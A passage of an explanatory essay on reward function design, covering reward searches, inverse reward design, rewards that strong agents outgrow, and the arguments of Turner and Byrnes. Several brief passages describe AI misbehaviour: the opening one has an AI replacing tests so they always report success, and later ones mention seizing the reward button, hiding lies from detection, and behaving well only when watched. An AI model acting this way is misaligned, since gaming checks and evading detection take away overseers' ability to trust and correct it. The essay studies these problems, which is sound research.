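Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Reward function design: a starter pack*, gives the example of an AI system that earns points when its code passes a set of tests. The system can get full marks by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. If the designer also measures fitness by those tests, the outer search will favour rewards that lead to this trick. Searches run by language models also need a safeguard like ARBO's, because the searching model might otherwise alter the scores.

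Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* offers a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences and warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences differ from the person's real ones.

### Reading a reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start from Singh and colleagues' definition but assume that the designer is the one with limitations. She writes a reward that works in the environments she has in mind and forgets about others. The robot treats her reward as evidence and tries to infer her true aim.

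Let u be her true aim, r the reward she wrote, and M the environment she had in mind. The method assumes that she is more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in M:

P(r | u, M) ∝ exp( β · 𝔼[ u(h) ] )

Here h is the robot's behaviour in M when it follows r, and β measures how good the designer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible aim u, P(u | r, M) ∝ P(r | u, M) · P(u).

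For example, suppose the robot in her test field can take six steps along a dirt path or a shortcut of four steps across grass, and each step costs 1. She writes a penalty for grass, so the robot takes the path. If she minds grass at 1 per square, the path is worth −6 to her and the shortcut −8. If she doesn't mind it, they are worth −6 and −4. Let β be 1, and suppose her only choice was whether to include the penalty. The probability that she would include it is then 0.88 if she minds grass and 0.12 if she doesn't. A robot that started with a 50% probability that she minds grass should now raise it to 88%.

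Suppose the robot later comes across lava. The test field had none, so a penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's route there. The robot therefore can't infer from the missing penalty whether the designer minds lava, and its belief about that stays the same. If it plans cautiously and gives weight to the worst case among the aims it considers plausible, it goes around the lava.

The full calculation takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out how well every reward the designer might have written would have done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either with a sample of rewards or by treating the robot's behaviour under the designer's reward as if she had demonstrated it herself. In their simulated world, the robot avoided lava even when the designer had not built a detector for it.

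A cautious robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't consider will also avoid harmless new things. It must also know which environments the designer actually considered. Booth and colleagues take their study as support for inverse reward design, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. But those participants had been asked to cover all the layouts, and a robot that assumed they had would have drawn the wrong conclusion about their aims.

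Inferring the designer's aim from a searched reward is harder still. In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward for medium lifetimes penalised eating fish. Inverse reward design, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues implemented it, assumes that the designer expects a nearly optimal agent, so the robot would wrongly infer that she dislikes fish. The method's general definition avoids this error if the robot knows which agent the reward was for.

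Later methods collect more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and then they combine these rewards into one estimate of her aim. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues ask the designer to choose between rewards, and they select the questions whose answers would be most informative. They report much better results in new environments than with the original method.

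### Rewards that an agent outgrows

A reward can also stop working because the agent improves. For an agent that maximises its reward perfectly, no reward can produce higher fitness than the fitness-based one, even if a different reward helped a weaker agent. The digging reward in the berry example helped the short-sighted agent but hurt the far-sighted one.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that the loss can be severe even when the reward is almost right. In its three-state example, the designer values a waiting state at 0, a middle state at −1, and a goal at a large number, say 100. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state takes, say, 98 steps on average to reach the middle state. There it can stay or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state. A full round averages 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step.

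Now let the reward for the middle state be 2 instead of −1. Going round earns 102 in 100 steps, or 1.02 per step, but staying in the middle state earns 2 per step. A perfect maximiser stays there for ever, and the designer gets −1 per step, the worst result possible.

Marklund and colleagues consider only agents that maximise their reward. Adding an agent that looks just one step ahead shows why a search might choose the altered reward in the first place:

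| Agent | Fitness per step, fitness-based reward | Fitness per step, altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 0 | 0.99 |
| Plans perfectly | 0.99 | −1 |

With the fitness-based reward, the one-step agent never leaves the waiting state, because the only other state it can reach gives a reward of −1. With the altered reward, it moves to the middle state, detects the reward of 100 at the goal, and goes there. A search that used the one-step agent would therefore pick the altered reward. If the agent were later replaced with a perfect planner, that reward would change the result from the best possible to the worst.

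Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for this three-state world. They mix the true reward with the value function, which gives credit for being on the way to the goal. However small the value function's share, a perfect maximiser of this mixture ends up at −1 per step if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They expect the same problem wherever an agent can't return to its goal often but can easily repeat a step towards it.

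Such a reward can also arise without a search. When people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, they tend to prefer the clip that ends in a promising position. The usual method for learning a reward from these choices assumes that people compared only what happened within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the simplest case, with one-step clips and unlimited data, the method recovers the value function instead of the reward. They cite agents trained on a learned reward for Montezuma's Revenge that climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there without completing the level. They also imagine an AI therapist that repeatedly gets a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute but never works towards a cure, because a cured patient would leave.

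A direct test of a searched reward would give the reward found for a weak agent, unchanged, to a stronger one. The experiments that varied an agent's planning depth mostly searched for a new reward at each depth instead. Fish-or-Bait comes closer to a direct test, because the best reward for 25,000 steps had already fallen behind by step 26,000. A longer life would not have helped, since that reward punished fishing. In the experiments by Booth and colleagues, one reward did well at γ = 0.8 but badly at γ = 0.99, where the agent was more far-sighted. The more far-sighted agent probably just learned more slowly, since the reward still pointed it towards food.

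Some searched rewards should still work when the agent becomes more capable. For example, the 2009 reward for Hungry-Thirsty would give even a perfect planner a reason to leave the water and eat.

### Taking the help away again

The designer can search again after each upgrade, or use potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. She can also phase out the extra reward. Knox and colleagues propose this for the crash penalty in driving, suggesting that it start low and rise to its true value as the driving improves. With a reward of 1 per kilometre, a beginner that crashes every three kilometres will learn to stay parked if the penalty is more than 3. A penalty of 2 lets it practise, but is far too low for a car that can drive well.

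This works only if the agent is still learning when the penalty reaches its true value. The designer also needs to know that value, so she still needs a correct fitness measure.

### Evolution as a search

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend, often cite evolution as a warning. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) is one example. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training a neural network is also a search for something that scores well, so the trained network may pursue things that coincided with a high score in training, and may keep pursuing them when they no longer lead to one.

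The reward-search experiments support part of this argument. The exhaustive searches included fitness-based rewards, but other rewards repeatedly won. In Fish-or-Bait, the winning reward even reversed the designer's preference. So a search for fitness can pass over agents that pursue fitness. It doesn't always do so, as the fitness-based winners in the study by Booth and colleagues show.

The experiments don't test whether neural networks form goals of their own. The researchers gave every agent a reward function and an algorithm for learning from it, and the search only chose which reward function to use. Ordinary training, by contrast, adjusts all of a network's weights at once and doesn't set aside any part of the network to hold a goal.

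### Does the agent want its reward?

Alex Turner draws a different lesson from evolution in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that aim at it, so selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward. If robots get a reward whenever they put rubbish in a bin, one that aims at tidy rooms will score as well as one that aims at reward. Turner was responding to many people's expectation that a sufficiently capable agent would pursue reward for its own sake, for example by seizing the button that delivers it.

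His argument also rests on how learning works. A policy-gradient update makes a robot that was rewarded for picking up rubbish more inclined to pick up rubbish. If the robot has never pressed the button, the update has no habit of pressing it to strengthen. If the robot understands that pressing the button would change what it aims at, it also has a reason not to press it. The theorems showing that an agent will end up maximising reward assume that it keeps trying every action, which no robot in the real world could do and survive.

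Turner concludes that a reward function is a tool for shaping an agent and shouldn't be read as a statement of what is good. The reward-search experiments support him, because a reward that punishes fishing doesn't express anything the designer believes and is justified only because agents trained on it do better.

Turner's claim that trained agents won't mainly pursue reward is harder to test this way. Sorg's planners choose the plan with the highest predicted total reward, so they pursue reward by construction. Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient agents without a model of the world. Zheng and colleagues used agents of this kind but measured only behaviour, and an agent that goes to object A for the reward behaves the same as one that pursues A itself. Turner also notes that he had not analysed agents that start as language models. Their earlier training text discusses reward, so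 they may already tend to think about it before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that tendency.

The answer affects how dangerous an outgrown reward is. Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that maximise their reward, but if Turner is right, a more capable agent may keep the habits it learned earlier and never find the policy the theorem describes.

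### Designing rewards before searching for them

Byrnes argues in *We need a field of reward function design* (2025) that researchers neglect the reward function, although changing a few lines of its code can change everything an agent learns to do. If a programmer reverses the signs of the rewards for winning and losing at Othello, a program that would have become superhuman at winning becomes superhuman at losing instead. Textbooks are mostly about how to maximise a given reward. Knox and colleagues found only four paragraphs in Sutton and Barto's book on designing a reward function without a known measure of performance.

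Byrnes expects researchers to return to reinforcement learning agents as a route to general AI, though he acknowledges that this is a minority view. He thinks such an agent with the wrong reward would be indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody knows what the right reward is. He sees some hope in the human brain, whose innate rewards produce compassion at least some of the time, and wants researchers to find out how.

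Byrnes's main technical worry is about rewards that depend only on observed behaviour. A designer who wants to punish lying can punish only the lies she detects, so the agent may learn to avoid getting caught. He therefore wants rewards that also depend on what happens inside the agent, as he believes human social drives do.

In the comments on the starter pack, a reader suggested a combinatorial search for good reward functions. Byrnes answered that a search is no help if every reward in the space leads to dangerous behaviour, so researchers first need a theory that gives them a space with some good rewards in it. He accepts that they would then have to find the right strengths within that space by trial and error. But he warns that the real world will differ from any test, and that an agent might, for instance, be compassionate towards other AI systems and indifferent to people.

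The experiments support Byrnes's claim that the reward space is important, since the searches could use only the features that researchers had put into it. Some of the searched rewards also depend on the agent's internal state, such as the errors in its model, and Byrnes counts curiosity as an example of the kind of reward he wants. But fitness in these experiments was food, distance or points, so we can't tell from them whether any reward produces an agent that cares about people.

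They also leave out the problem of detection. In a simulator, the fitness function can score everything the agent does. Outside a simulator, an agent that behaves well only while someone is watching may get the same score as an honest agent, in which case the search would not favour the honest one.
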